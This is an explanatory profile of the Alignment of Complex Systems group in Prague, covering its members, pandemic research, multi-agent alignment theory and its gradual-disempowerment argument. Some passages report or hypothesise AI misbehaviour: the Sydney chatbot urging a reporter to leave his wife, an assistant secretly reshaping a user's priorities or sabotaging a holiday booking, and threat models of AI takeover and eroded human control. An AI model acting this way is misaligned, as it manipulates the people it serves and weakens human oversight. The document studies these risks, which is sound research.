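# The researchers of the Alignment of Complex Systems group: Jan Kulveit, Tomáš Gavenčiak and their collaborators

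## Who the researchers are and how the group formed

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) is a small research group at Charles University in Prague. Jan Kulveit, who trained as a physicist, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, who came from mathematics and computer science, announced it in 2022. Its members use theory and experiments to study what happens when many AI systems, people and institutions interact. Since 2025, Kulveit and several co-authors have warned that people could gradually lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power.

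The group works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them. Much of its work concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict text, and its developers then tune it to answer questions and act for users. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview of May 2024, Filan described the result as text prediction with a layer of trying to be helpful, truthful and nice on top. An "agent" is anything whose behaviour an observer can understand better by describing it as pursuing goals, regardless of what goes on inside it. A person is an agent, and so is a company, a political movement or an AI system that negotiates a purchase.

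### Two careers before the group

Kulveit holds a doctorate in physics from Charles University and has a background in complex networks, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*, an undated profile from a programme that trains AI-safety researchers. Foresight Institute's *Jan Kulveit* lists among his interests phase transitions and nucleation theory, the study of how a new state of matter, such as ice in cold water, first forms. In both, many simple parts together produce an abrupt change in the whole. He told Filan that the chances of aligning AI would be better with something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than with a collection of heuristics. Outside academia he co-founded an IT company, two social businesses and the Czech chapter of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia.

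Before ACS he was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, where he worked on AI alignment, existential risk (the danger that humanity dies out or loses its long-term potential) and macrostrategy (the study of which present choices matter most for the long-run future). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to let philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists work on very large questions with less of the usual academic pressure. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and acknowledges that it is not unbiased. The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

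Gavenčiak's background was more technical. He worked on graph theory (the mathematics of networks), the complexity of algorithms, and algorithmic game theory, the study of what self-interested players will do and how hard it is to compute the outcome. His employers included the Department of Applied Mathematics at Charles University, the algorithms group at ETH Zurich, the Czech Technical University, Google Zurich and CZ.NIC, the registry of Czech internet domains. He then became an independent AI alignment researcher, supported by EA Grants, a funding scheme of the effective altruism movement. He also wrote research software, including Rain, a framework for distributing computations, and GameGym, a game theory library.

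### What they did in the pandemic

Kulveit and Gavenčiak had published together on a subject outside AI before ACS existed. In early 2020, FHI researchers including Kulveit founded the Epidemic Forecasting project. According to Sandberg, it prepared policy analysis for officials of several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. According to his MATS profile, Kulveit has also advised the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the Czech government.

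Later that year, *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann et al., 2020) estimated how much each of the common government measures had slowed the first wave. The paper appeared in *Science* with 19 authors, including Gavenčiak and Kulveit, as well as Gavin Leech, who later worked with ACS.

Most governments imposed several measures within a few weeks, so nobody could tell from one country alone which measure had reduced infections. The team therefore compared 41 countries, 34 of them European, between 22 January and 30 May 2020. Two team members separately entered the dates of every measure from primary sources and checked them against public datasets. The countries differed enough for the comparison to work. For an average pair of measures, the data contained 504 country-days on which one was in force without the other.

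The statistical model worked backwards from the counts of cases and deaths. From these it inferred how many people had caught the virus on each day, and from the new infections it inferred the reproduction number, R_t, which is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. It then related the daily values of R_t to the measures in force, across all countries and days at once. The approach needed no assumptions about who meets whom or how infectious each age group is. These were the main estimates:

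| Measure | Reduction in R_t | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
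| Stay-at-home order, on top of all the others | 13% | −5 to 31% |

The intervals are wide partly because they include real differences between countries, and three of them extend below zero. The effects multiply. R_t averaged 3.3 without any measures, so closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people brings it to roughly 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58, or about 0.97. This is just below 1, so the epidemic would shrink. All the measures together cut R_t by 77% (67 to 85%).

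So some countries might have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home. Earlier studies had found a large effect for "lockdown", but Brauner and colleagues pointed out that those studies had counted several other measures as part of it. The 13% in the table is only the effect that a stay-at-home order added after a country had closed its schools and businesses and banned gatherings.

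To test how robust these estimates were, the team reran the analysis under 206 variations of the data and assumptions. Closing schools and universities still had a large effect (above 35%) in 96% of them, and the ten-person limit did in 99%. But the data were observational, and most countries had closed schools and universities at almost the same time, so the model could not separate their effects. It also could not distinguish infections prevented in classrooms from those prevented because the closures made other people more cautious.

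Closing schools had a smaller effect in the second wave. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, studied 17 measures in 114 regions of seven European countries during that wave. Leech, Gavenčiak and Kulveit were again co-authors, as was Seth Flaxman, whose first-wave analysis had been criticised in the *Science* paper for resting on too little data. Closing all schools and universities now reduced R_t by only 7% (4 to 10%). The likeliest reason is that schools had meanwhile introduced testing, distancing and ventilation, which left less for a closure to prevent. The alarm caused by the first closures may also have worn off. The second-wave estimates predicted the third wave better than the older ones did, which is decent evidence that the change was real. A policy's effect depended on how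 people and institutions had already adapted, and ACS later worked on this sort of problem in systems that also include AI.

### A university group with a nonprofit beside it

Kulveit founded ACS with Gavenčiak after leaving FHI. The group's academic home is the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute at Charles University where statistical physicists work alongside evolutionary biologists, anthropologists, ecologists and philosophers. A nonprofit also supports the group. The founders' first collaborators were Mihaly Barasz and Leech, who also helped write the announcement.

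The founders chose to base the group at a university, although much alignment research happens in companies and independent nonprofits. They thought that people around LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, sometimes underrated the talent and knowledge in academia. They also liked parts of academic culture and expected critics at the university to hold them to good norms. A practical reason was that years of independent research hurt the prospects of people who want an academic career, and do so less in a group that can supervise master's and doctoral theses.

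They described parts of academic culture as dysfunctional. The nonprofit was meant to give them flexibility and let them pay competitive salaries. A second legal entity can also give a group a way around administrative obstacles like those Anders Sandberg describes at FHI. According to Sandberg, it took the equivalent of 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also says much of a £13.3 million grant stayed unspent because the faculty could not, and later would not, process the hiring. Sandberg was a member of the institute, which the faculty shut, and the faculty would no doubt give a different account.

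The group's early funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker in AI safety, and at its launch ACS described itself as fully funded. The Fund has continued to support it. According to the Fund's 2025 grant list, as reproduced by the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave ACS $400,000, with a further $306,000 in matching pledges. The formal recipient was Epistea, a Czech association. Gavenčiak had earlier worked with Epistea Lab on applied rationality and education. Although ACS is an academic group, it has relied at least partly on donors who already take the risks of AI seriously.

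### Members, affiliates and co-authors

In the May 2024 interview, Kulveit named four collaborators within the group: Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Nora Ammann. An undated Center for Theoretical Study page, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists the same people, with Kulveit as coordinator, and adds Marek Hudík. Both sources list von Stengel as part of the group, not as an outside collaborator.

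Kulveit admitted that they were spreading themselves thin at the time. They were working on a theory of agents with limited powers of reasoning and looking for mathematics that could describe hierarchical agency, the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that compose it. The rest of their work was experiments in which LLMs negotiated with each other or combined their preferences. The group had built its own software, InterLab, for these experiments.

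Ammann founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) with TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova. It is a fellowship for people who bring ideas from other disciplines to AI safety. For a time she also worked half-time at ACS as a research manager and researcher. By May 2024 she had moved most of her effort to PIBBSS and remained at ACS as a research affiliate. Kulveit thought the two organisations shared much of their taste but had different purposes. PIBBSS began as a programme that fellows pass through, while ACS was meant to give researchers long-term jobs. PIBBSS also covers subjects that ACS would not, such as law, and one fellow worked on suing AI companies over the risks they create.

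MATS's *Raymond Douglas*, also undated, describes Douglas as a senior researcher at ACS who works on the effects of powerful AI on society and on how agency works in AI systems, though neither list includes the name. Douglas too worked on the pandemic before joining the group, publishing epidemiological research and advising the British government, but is not an author of either COVID-19 paper above.

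Douglas and Kulveit's main joint work is the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Longterm Wiki lists its authors as Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The first three have ties to ACS, but the other three appear on neither list of its members and are best counted as outside co-authors.

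Rose Hadshar, who is outside the group, has also written with Kulveit. She was a project manager at FHI, then a contract researcher on AI governance, and is now a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, according to its page *Rose Hadshar*. Her 2025 publications there include one with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden on how a small group could use AI to seize power, which is nearly the opposite of the slow process that worries Kulveit and Douglas.

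| Name | Role, with date of source | Background and joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Co-founder and principal investigator (May 2024); at the Center for Theoretical Study (October 2026) | Physics, FHI; both COVID-19 papers; gradual disempowerment paper |
| Tomáš Gavenčiak | Core of the group (2022); member (May 2024) | Graph theory, algorithms, game theory; both COVID-19 papers |
| Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel | Members (May 2024) | Took part in the group's work on theory and LLM experiments |
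| Nora Ammann | Research affiliate (May 2024) | Co-founder of PIBBSS; gradual disempowerment paper |
| Raymond Douglas | Senior researcher (undated) | Epidemiology; gradual disempowerment paper |
| Marek Hudík | Contributor at the Center (undated) | Research on natural and artificial intelligence |
| Gavin Leech | Initial collaborator (2022) | Both COVID-19 papers; founding announcement |
| Mihaly Barasz | Initial collaborator (2022) | Joined at the group's launch |
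| Rose Hadshar | Outside co-author; at Forethought (undated) | Formerly at FHI; has written with Kulveit |
| Deger Turan, David Krueger, David Duvenaud | Outside co-authors (2025) | Gradual disempowerment paper |

In October 2025 the group was recruiting outside Prague as well as in it. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) offered contracts of one to two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000. One post was for a "polymath" to work on gradual disempowerment through economics, history or theory. The others were for research on how LLMs conceive of themselves, how they behave towards one another, and how ideologies spread among them.

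The advertisement, *ACS is hiring*, openly described heavy travel, weak feedback on some of the research and the psychological strain of the subject. It also claimed that the group forecasts better than typical "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, and that it had understood several advances in LLMs before they became public knowledge. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. Kulveit conceded in a footnote that the group spends little time on forecasts for an external audience, and said that it generally does not publish ideas that would mainly speed up AI.

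Kulveit has stayed in academia in Prague. Czech Radio's *Hrozí, že kvůli AI přestanou státy potřebovat své občany*, published on 2 October 2026, introduced him as an expert at the Center for Theoretical Study who researches complex systems made up of people and AIs. He still used the pandemic as a comparison, saying that people at the start of September 2026 had been in the same position as Europeans when case counts began to arrive from Wuhan, who thought nothing of the kind could reach them.

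## Why they study many agents rather than one AI and one user

Much research on AI alignment starts from the simple case of one AI system meant to serve one person or company. Kulveit told Filan that this leaves out too much of the real problem. Even a single user has conflicting wishes, and AI systems will work among companies, states and other AI systems that also have some power.

### Problems at many boundaries

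In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group introduced the term "alignment interface" for a boundary between two systems with different goals. There is one between a developer and its AI and another between a state and its citizens, each with its own alignment problem. Researchers usually work on one interface and set the others aside, which is reasonable if the problems hardly affect each other. For example, one plan is to align the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people in all areas, with its creators and assume that it will then sort out politics.

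The founders thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. For example, an AI whose only unusual skill is understanding and persuading people could follow its owner's instructions perfectly and still disrupt elections or relations between states. They also wanted to study an "ecosystem" of AI systems in which none is strong enough to take over. Dangerous patterns might emerge there without anyone designing them and begin to behave as though they had goals of their own.

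Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, rejected this approach in a comment under the announcement. He called the interface between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal, and vastly qualitatively different" from all the others. He granted that an employee selling an AI company's code to China, for example, could be fatal for the world, but argued that the skills that prevent such a theft have nothing to do with building a very intelligent system that does not kill everyone. He said that nobody had a plan for building such a system, and that without one, success at every other interface would not save anyone.

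Yudkowsky also suspected that people who understood the technical problem often stayed quiet because they had nothing to propose, which left the work to eager people who did not understand it. He thought these people chose problems that looked more solvable, and that a neat diagram of interfaces made those problems seem relevant to the technical one. He allowed that work on governance could have some value if the people doing it openly admitted that a technical solution was missing.

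Kulveit replied that their deeper disagreement was about whether change is continuous. He reads Yudkowsky as imagining a sharp line between weak systems that are harmless but cannot help with alignment and strong ones that could help but will kill people by default. Kulveit expects mostly gradual change, which would let developers with decent tools for inspecting and overseeing AI notice the danger and slow down. In that scenario, politics would become very strange before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and the strongest AI would remain weaker than the rest of the world, which would resist a takeover. Relations among many agents would then be part of the central problem. He conceded that under Yudkowsky's assumptions he would be much more pessimistic about his own work.

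Other commenters doubted that continuity was the crux. One pointed out that Kulveit had combined three separate assumptions:

- Models that behave very differently are also far apart in the space of possible models.
- AI will advance slowly.
- Developers can build models too weak to threaten humanity but strong enough to help with alignment.

Another commenter had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky did, but didn't think continuity was the main point of disagreement. Kulveit answered that he had deliberately skipped several steps. Continuity mattered to him because it affects other questions, such as whether AI systems will do much of the alignment research and whether companies and states will hand over important thinking to AI.

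The commenters seem right that continuous progress does not settle the matter. An AI can still improve smoothly past the point where its safeguards stop working, and the last safe system may not give a clear warning. Kulveit's case holds even if the developer's interface is hard to solve, provided that solving it would leave serious problems elsewhere or that nobody can solve it in isolation. Much therefore depends on whether one aligned AI could fix everything else.

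Useful evidence would show whether safety methods that work on one generation of models keep working on much stronger ones, and whether the leading AI stays weaker than everyone else combined. Since 2022 several companies have had models of similar ability, and AI has become a subject of ordinary politics, which is closer to what Kulveit expected. But this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, whose claim is about systems more powerful than any in use so far.

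### Agents made of other agents

Many of the agents in this picture consist of smaller agents, as a company consists of employees. The researchers call the whole a "superagent" and its parts "subagents". Kulveit uses the same test to decide whether a group or a person counts as an agent, and he takes that test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A superagent need not be powerful. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much.

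Game theory describes agents on one level, such as two companies or two countries, and gives exact meanings to words like "threat" and "cooperation". The founders wanted an equally good theory of the relation between a whole and its parts, a "vertical game theory". Social choice theory mostly covers the upward direction, from the parts to the whole. It combines individual preferences, for instance by voting, but the result is a decision or a contract, not an agent that could want something from the voters.

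Markets work in both directions, since traders move prices and also respond to them. But traders in these models can only buy and sell, whereas members of a real group also advise each other and make private deals. Kulveit told Filan that even a few deals outside the market change how it behaves. He also worried that the parts with less computing power would lose out.

Suppose a cult has persuaded its members to want exactly what it wants. The members approve of what they are doing, and a comparison of utility functions (numerical descriptions of what each party wants) finds no conflict, yet they seem to have lost something. Kulveit describes this as a superagent draining agency from its parts, whereas a good family has some agency as a whole and also makes its members more capable. The parts can also take so much agency that the whole falls apart.

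*Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which Kulveit wrote as a conversation with the AI model Claude, sets out what a good theory would need. It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that a company can be both a whole made of people and a part of something larger. It should let different levels hold different beliefs. It must also express goals that one level has about another, such as a company's goal that its employees become more loyal. Ideally, it would define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

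When a reader asked whether people in AI alignment rely too much on mathematics, Kulveit answered that a formula keeps its meaning better than a phrase does. If a developer trains a model to be "less surprised" in the ordinary sense, the result depends on how the model understands "surprised", and heavy training may distort that understanding. An exact measure of surprise doesn't have this weakness. He wants similar precision about how an AI's values may change.

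The gap may be smaller than the founders suggested. One commenter on the announcement noted that organisational economics already includes a good deal of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The founders had acknowledged that economics, sociology and evolutionary biology offer partial answers. But standard models of the firm usually take the employee's wishes as given and are used to work out which incentives will be effective. A new theory would be valuable if it could predict when an organisation will change what its members want instead of paying them.

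### People who want conflicting things

The same difficulty appears within a single person. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) described it in *The self-unalignment problem*; the ideas were mostly Kulveit's, and Hadshar did most of the writing. Alignment is a relation between two systems, so its meaning depends on the system the AI serves (the "principal"). A principal is self-unaligned if its parts have different goals. In their toy model, a principal has a set of parts with different goals, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule that turns the parts' preferences into actions.

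Suppose a person must choose between jobs A and B. Two parts of this person, the wish for security and the wish to live near friends, each value A at 1 and B at 0. A third part, ambition, values A at 0 and B at 5. All three agree on the facts about both jobs. A wins 2 to 1 if the parts vote, but B wins 5 to 2 if the person adds up the values. "Aligned with this person" therefore has two meanings, which lead to different jobs.

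Kulveit and Hadshar also considered Pareto-optimal aggregation, which rules out an option if another is better for at least one part and worse for none. It rules out no job here, because each is the favourite of at least one part. The result of the sum is also easily changed. If ambition valued B at only 1, A would win under both rules. An AI that strengthened one part, or made it better at arguing its case, could therefore change what the person "wants".

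The essay gives an example of how each reading can go wrong. In the first, an AI accepts a person's stated decision to become more productive at work. Friends, family and sport compete for the person's attention, so the AI could succeed by making the person care less about them. In the second, an AI considers the parts of the person behind a stated decision. Its user asks for a nice holiday destination for a couple. The AI works out that the user would want to break up after enough reflection, so it books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel.

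Kulveit and Hadshar found no existing proposal that was both satisfactory and precise enough to use in training. A theorem by Andrew Critch, for example, shows that if an AI serves several parties with different beliefs and its policy is Pareto-optimal, it must over time give priority to whichever party best predicts what the AI observes. A party with a poor model of the world would gradually lose influence, which Kulveit and Hadshar found "somewhat cruel". Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have AI do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit and Hadshar considered it a good list of wishes, but nobody had translated it into code.

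Kulveit and Hadshar's real-world case was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The case shows how vague the word "aligned" is, although most people saw it as plain misalignment. The reporter presumably wanted a shocking story, which he got. Microsoft wanted a chatbot that was helpful, engaging and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. Kulveit and Hadshar did not claim that Sydney was serving any of these wishes, and the case does not show that it was.

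One reader suggested avoiding the problem by building an AI that follows instructions and does no damage, arguing that damage is easier to define than human values. Another replied that people also disagree about what counts as damage, for instance whether surgery to lengthen someone's legs is harm or improvement.

A more basic objection is that a single mind is a poor example of many agents. A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* wrote that the idea of a mind as many agents has long been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Anyone can describe a mind that way, but the description is not very useful, and the commenter expected the same to be true of the first AGIs. Another commenter, under the 2022 announcement, unintentionally showed how easy such descriptions can be to make. A neural network with three layers can count as one agent or as three that pass messages,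 and its training is identical either way.

Kulveit had already told the first of these critics that he expects an early AGI to be a composite in much the same way as a human mind, but that restates the disagreement. The essay offers a better defence, which is that the parts need not be agents. The job example needs only conflicting wishes and more than one way to combine them. Experiments could test whether talk of subagents adds anything. A model with several subagents would be useful if it predicted people's reversals and compromises better than an equally complex model of one agent. With AI systems, researchers can also look for separate goals inside the network and switch them off one at a time.

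### Language models as predictive minds

Kulveit hopes to build the missing mathematics on active inference, a theory from neuroscience most associated with Karl Friston. It starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. The theory explains action in the same way. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but is not, can remove the error by dropping the expectation or by picking up the cup. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes such an agent as reasoning backwards from the assumption that it has achieved its goals to the actions that would most probably have led there.

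Some expectations must resist correction, or a freezing person would come to expect the cold. In the theory, these are "fixed priors", and they function as goals. A person who has a fixed expectation of normal body temperature and has experienced winter expects to wear a coat outside, and so picks one up. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists largely accept the theory's account of perception but disagree about its account of action. He was unsure about the most ambitious versions of the theory, which try to cover all living things.

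*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applied the theory to LLMs. Roman Leventov, the only author from outside ACS, belonged to the Gaia Consortium. The paper compared an LLM's training to perception, since the model predicts text and learns from its errors. The model's input is unusual, resembling scraps of conversation overheard from different years and places, with fact and fiction mixed. Confident false statements are therefore unsurprising, because the model has no fixed place in the world from which to tell fact from fiction.

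LLMs also act, in the authors' view, because people follow their advice, publish their text and connect them to other software. But the models barely learned from the consequences, since a new generation appeared only about once a year. The authors saw three ways in which this loop might close, each faster than the one before:

1. Text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next.
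2. Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

As the loop tightened, they expected models to become more like agents and more aware of themselves. A person who saw the world only through dozens of security cameras could find out which figure was them by waving a hand. As evidence, Kulveit later told Filan that other companies' LLMs often called themselves ChatGPT. This suggests that models guess what they are from text about earlier models, but the guess was wrong, so it is weak evidence of growing self-awareness.

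Filan objected that pure text prediction gives a model nothing like a fixed prior, and that the later training that might supply one is shallow, since undoing a very large model's safety training cost less than $100. Kulveit agreed that humans are different, because they build their whole picture of the world around needs they have from the start.

The claim about the missing loop is now partly out of date. An AI agent in 2026 can run a program, read the error message and try again within seconds. Developers also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so the results of actions change the model. Kulveit and colleagues already knew of simpler cases but called them minimal, because a model's actions after release still did not affect its later training. By that stricter standard, how far the claim still holds in 2026 depends on how much of their agents'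 working records developers use for training, and how soon.

Reinforcement learning also makes the paper's boldest prediction harder to check. The paper predicted that a closed loop would give models a drive to change the world even if developers made no effort to make them more agent-like, but developers now make that effort. A fair test would train two matched models without rewards for completing tasks, one on the effects of its own outputs and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first became neither better at recognising itself nor more inclined to influence its surroundings, that would be evidence against the prediction.

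### The mathematics so far

In May 2024 Kulveit called the search for a theory of hierarchical agency "a bit of a moonshot project". He pointed out that game theory had required some of the best mathematicians of the last century. The group's formal papers since then have dealt with a more tractable problem, the behaviour of agents with limited reasoning.

David Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) presented *Free-Energy Equilibria* at a workshop on human feedback for AI alignment. Their co-authors were Lancelot Da Costa, Conor Heins, Vojtech Kovarik, Julian Gutierrez, Michael Wooldridge and Kulveit. Each agent in their framework has beliefs about how events will unfold and preferences about how they should, both expressed as probabilities. The agent tries to minimize the gap between the two, called its "free energy".

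In a simplified example, an agent's preferences give a warm room a probability of 0.9. The agent believes the room will be warm with probability 0.3 if the heating stays off and 0.8 if it turns the heating on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, is about 1.03 with the heating off and 0.04 with it on, so the agent turns the heating on.

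With several agents, one agent's choice affects what the others can expect. "Free-Energy Equilibria" defines a new family of equilibria for this situation and relates them to existing ones in game theory. To study cooperation, it compares these equilibria with the outcome when the agents minimise free energy jointly. The framework allows for agents with mistaken beliefs and different degrees of rationality, which suits interactions between people and AI. But it mainly describes agents on one level. Joint minimisation treats the group somewhat like a single agent, but doesn't yet explain how a group could set out to change its members.

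Five of the same authors, with Gavenčiak listed first, wrote a follow-up, *Path Divergence Objective*, about decisions by agents that can observe only part of their environment. ML Anthology, an incomplete bibliography, lists it under a 2024 NeurIPS workshop and lists no later formal paper by Kulveit on these questions.

Other researchers have continued in the same direction. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, proposed a game-theoretic version of Friston's principle for groups without central coordination. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, had active inference agents play games and measured expected free energy for the whole group. The group did not necessarily minimise it, even though each member chose actions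 to minimise its own. So a theory that uses the same kind of agent at every level has to specify when a group of such agents is itself one.

A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* sketched a possible criterion for when two agents count as one, and called it extremely simplistic. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and wishes would make it the single best option. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player's toss can show intent, because a player who fears that the opponent will match any definite choice does best to be random. The pair's joint choice cannot show intent, because it makes all four results equally likely, and some definite combination would have served the pair at least as well, whatever it wanted. If both choose heads, the joint choice can show intent, since the pair may want exactly that result. The criterion is exact,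 but it leaves out how the pair might change what either player wants.

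## Kulveit and Douglas on the gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies, states and cultures could stop needing most people. They serve people partly because they depend on human work and thinking. If AI takes over both, people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without any AI trying to seize it.

The paper came out in January 2025 and lists Kulveit and Douglas as equal contributors. Their co-author Ammann had worked on bringing ideas from biology and the social sciences into AI safety. Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who once led a team at the AI company Anthropic. Krueger is also a machine-learning researcher, and Turan works on forecasting. A shorter version appeared later in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the blunter title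 *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. This version is a position paper, which argues for a view and does not have to report experiments.

The phrase was slightly older. Eisenpress (2024) had published *Gradual AI Disempowerment* in February 2024 on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The piece was about whether an AI takeover could happen gradually.

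### Companies and states that run on AI

Kulveit described the core of the argument to Filan in May 2024. Companies already think with a mixture of human brains and software such as spreadsheets. He saw no reason why a company or a state couldn't move more and more of its thinking to AI and still be an agent with its own goals. The company or state would carry on, but the individual people in it would have little power.

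He believes that institutions treat people well largely out of self-interest. A company that depends on its employees' thinking has a reason to treat them well, and they can bargain with it. If their thinking becomes less useful, he expects the good treatment to disappear by default.

Kulveit's main analogy was with states rich in natural resources. A government funded by oil or diamonds depends less on its citizens, which weakens their bargaining power, and such countries tend to be less democratic. Filan objected that Norway has plenty of oil and Australia has gigantic mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before they found the resources, and that the order may matter. He expected a correlation across many countries and didn't think a few exceptions revealed much about the mechanism.

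This is a reasonable reply, but it partly undermines the warning. Today's democracies will also have had elections and courts long before AI does most of the work, so by Kulveit's account they should turn out more like Norway. His best answer would be that Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except revenue, including running the ministries, teaching children and serving in the police. AI might be able to do those jobs, which oil can't, so no oil state fully tests the argument.

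*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same analogy to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It describes most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have shared a good deal of their oil money with citizens while giving them little say in politics. A state could do the same with AI money, so redistribution alone would not preserve people's influence. The tax might even add to the danger by making the state dependent on AI profits, which is what Kulveit and Douglas worry about.

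### How the losses could reinforce each other

The 2025 paper extended the argument from companies and states to culture, and to the links between all three. It starts from the claim that these systems give people roughly what they want, both because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't function without human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

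| System | How people influence it now | How AI could weaken that influence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | They do the work, make business decisions and choose what to buy | AI does the work more cheaply and makes more of the decisions |
| Culture | They create ideas, pass them on and keep each other company | AI produces more of the art and conversation, and ideas need human minds less in order to spread |
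| State | They vote, pay taxes and staff the government | AI profits supply the taxes, and AI does much of the administration |

The paper's example for the state is a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 in tax from wages. If a tenth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses £8. If AI profits later supply £90 and wages only £10, the same strike or emigration costs it £1.

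Competition makes it hard for anyone to avoid replacing people with AI. A law firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will lose clients to one that uses better and cheaper AI. Kulveit and Douglas expect decision-makers everywhere to face the same pressure, and those who resist it to lose their place to those who don't. They also think AI will be better at following incentives that are already bad for people. For instance, an app that makes money from compulsive use will make more if an AI designs it.

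Losing influence over one system would then weaken people's ability to keep it over the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to influence politicians and public opinion. If those companies succeeded, they would become richer still. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over what their citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for people to organise.

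States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide without any help from AI. But Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors point out that these states still relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit. A thriving human population also uses a substantial share of the world's resources, and people with no power to claim those resources might eventually be unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and Douglas's group therefore sees a risk of extinction, and admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

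### Whether loyal AI would protect people

Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient to prevent gradual disempowerment. Some critics think it would no longer threaten humanity's existence if developers learned to build AI assistants that faithfully serve their users. Everyone could then have an assistant that reads every proposed law, notices the danger early and negotiates on their behalf.

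Kulveit (2025) gave part of the reason in his February essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, where he asked how an ordinary person would come to have a superhuman AI that served them faithfully. The smartest systems will probably come from a powerful company or a government, and the process that creates them will also shape whom they serve. By then, weaker AI will already have changed how those institutions work and what they have reason to care about. An ordinary person would have such an AI only if individuals had already gained much of the power that companies and states hold now.

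Even perfectly loyal AI assistants might not end the competition. Suppose two shopkeepers would both prefer to keep their staff, but either could take the other's customers by automating alone. Each assistant would recommend automating unless the shopkeepers could agree not to and enforce the agreement. AI could make such agreements much easier to negotiate and check. So the outcome depends a lot on whether AI helps people cooperate more than it increases what they gain by not cooperating.

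*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better in all these respects. AI could even increase people's effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake. This is a good objection to treating every delegated decision as a loss. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice loses nothing important, as long as they can still change doctors. Kulveit considered replying sarcastically that humans would then stay in control by doing exactly what the AIs told them, but he called this reply a strawman and conceded that better thinking, by AI or anyone else, might solve the problem.

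*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world LLM use, suggests that even AI assistants could start the process. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such a team might win because it is more efficient, even if its output reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. Important work could then drift away from what people want while a person is still nominally in charge.

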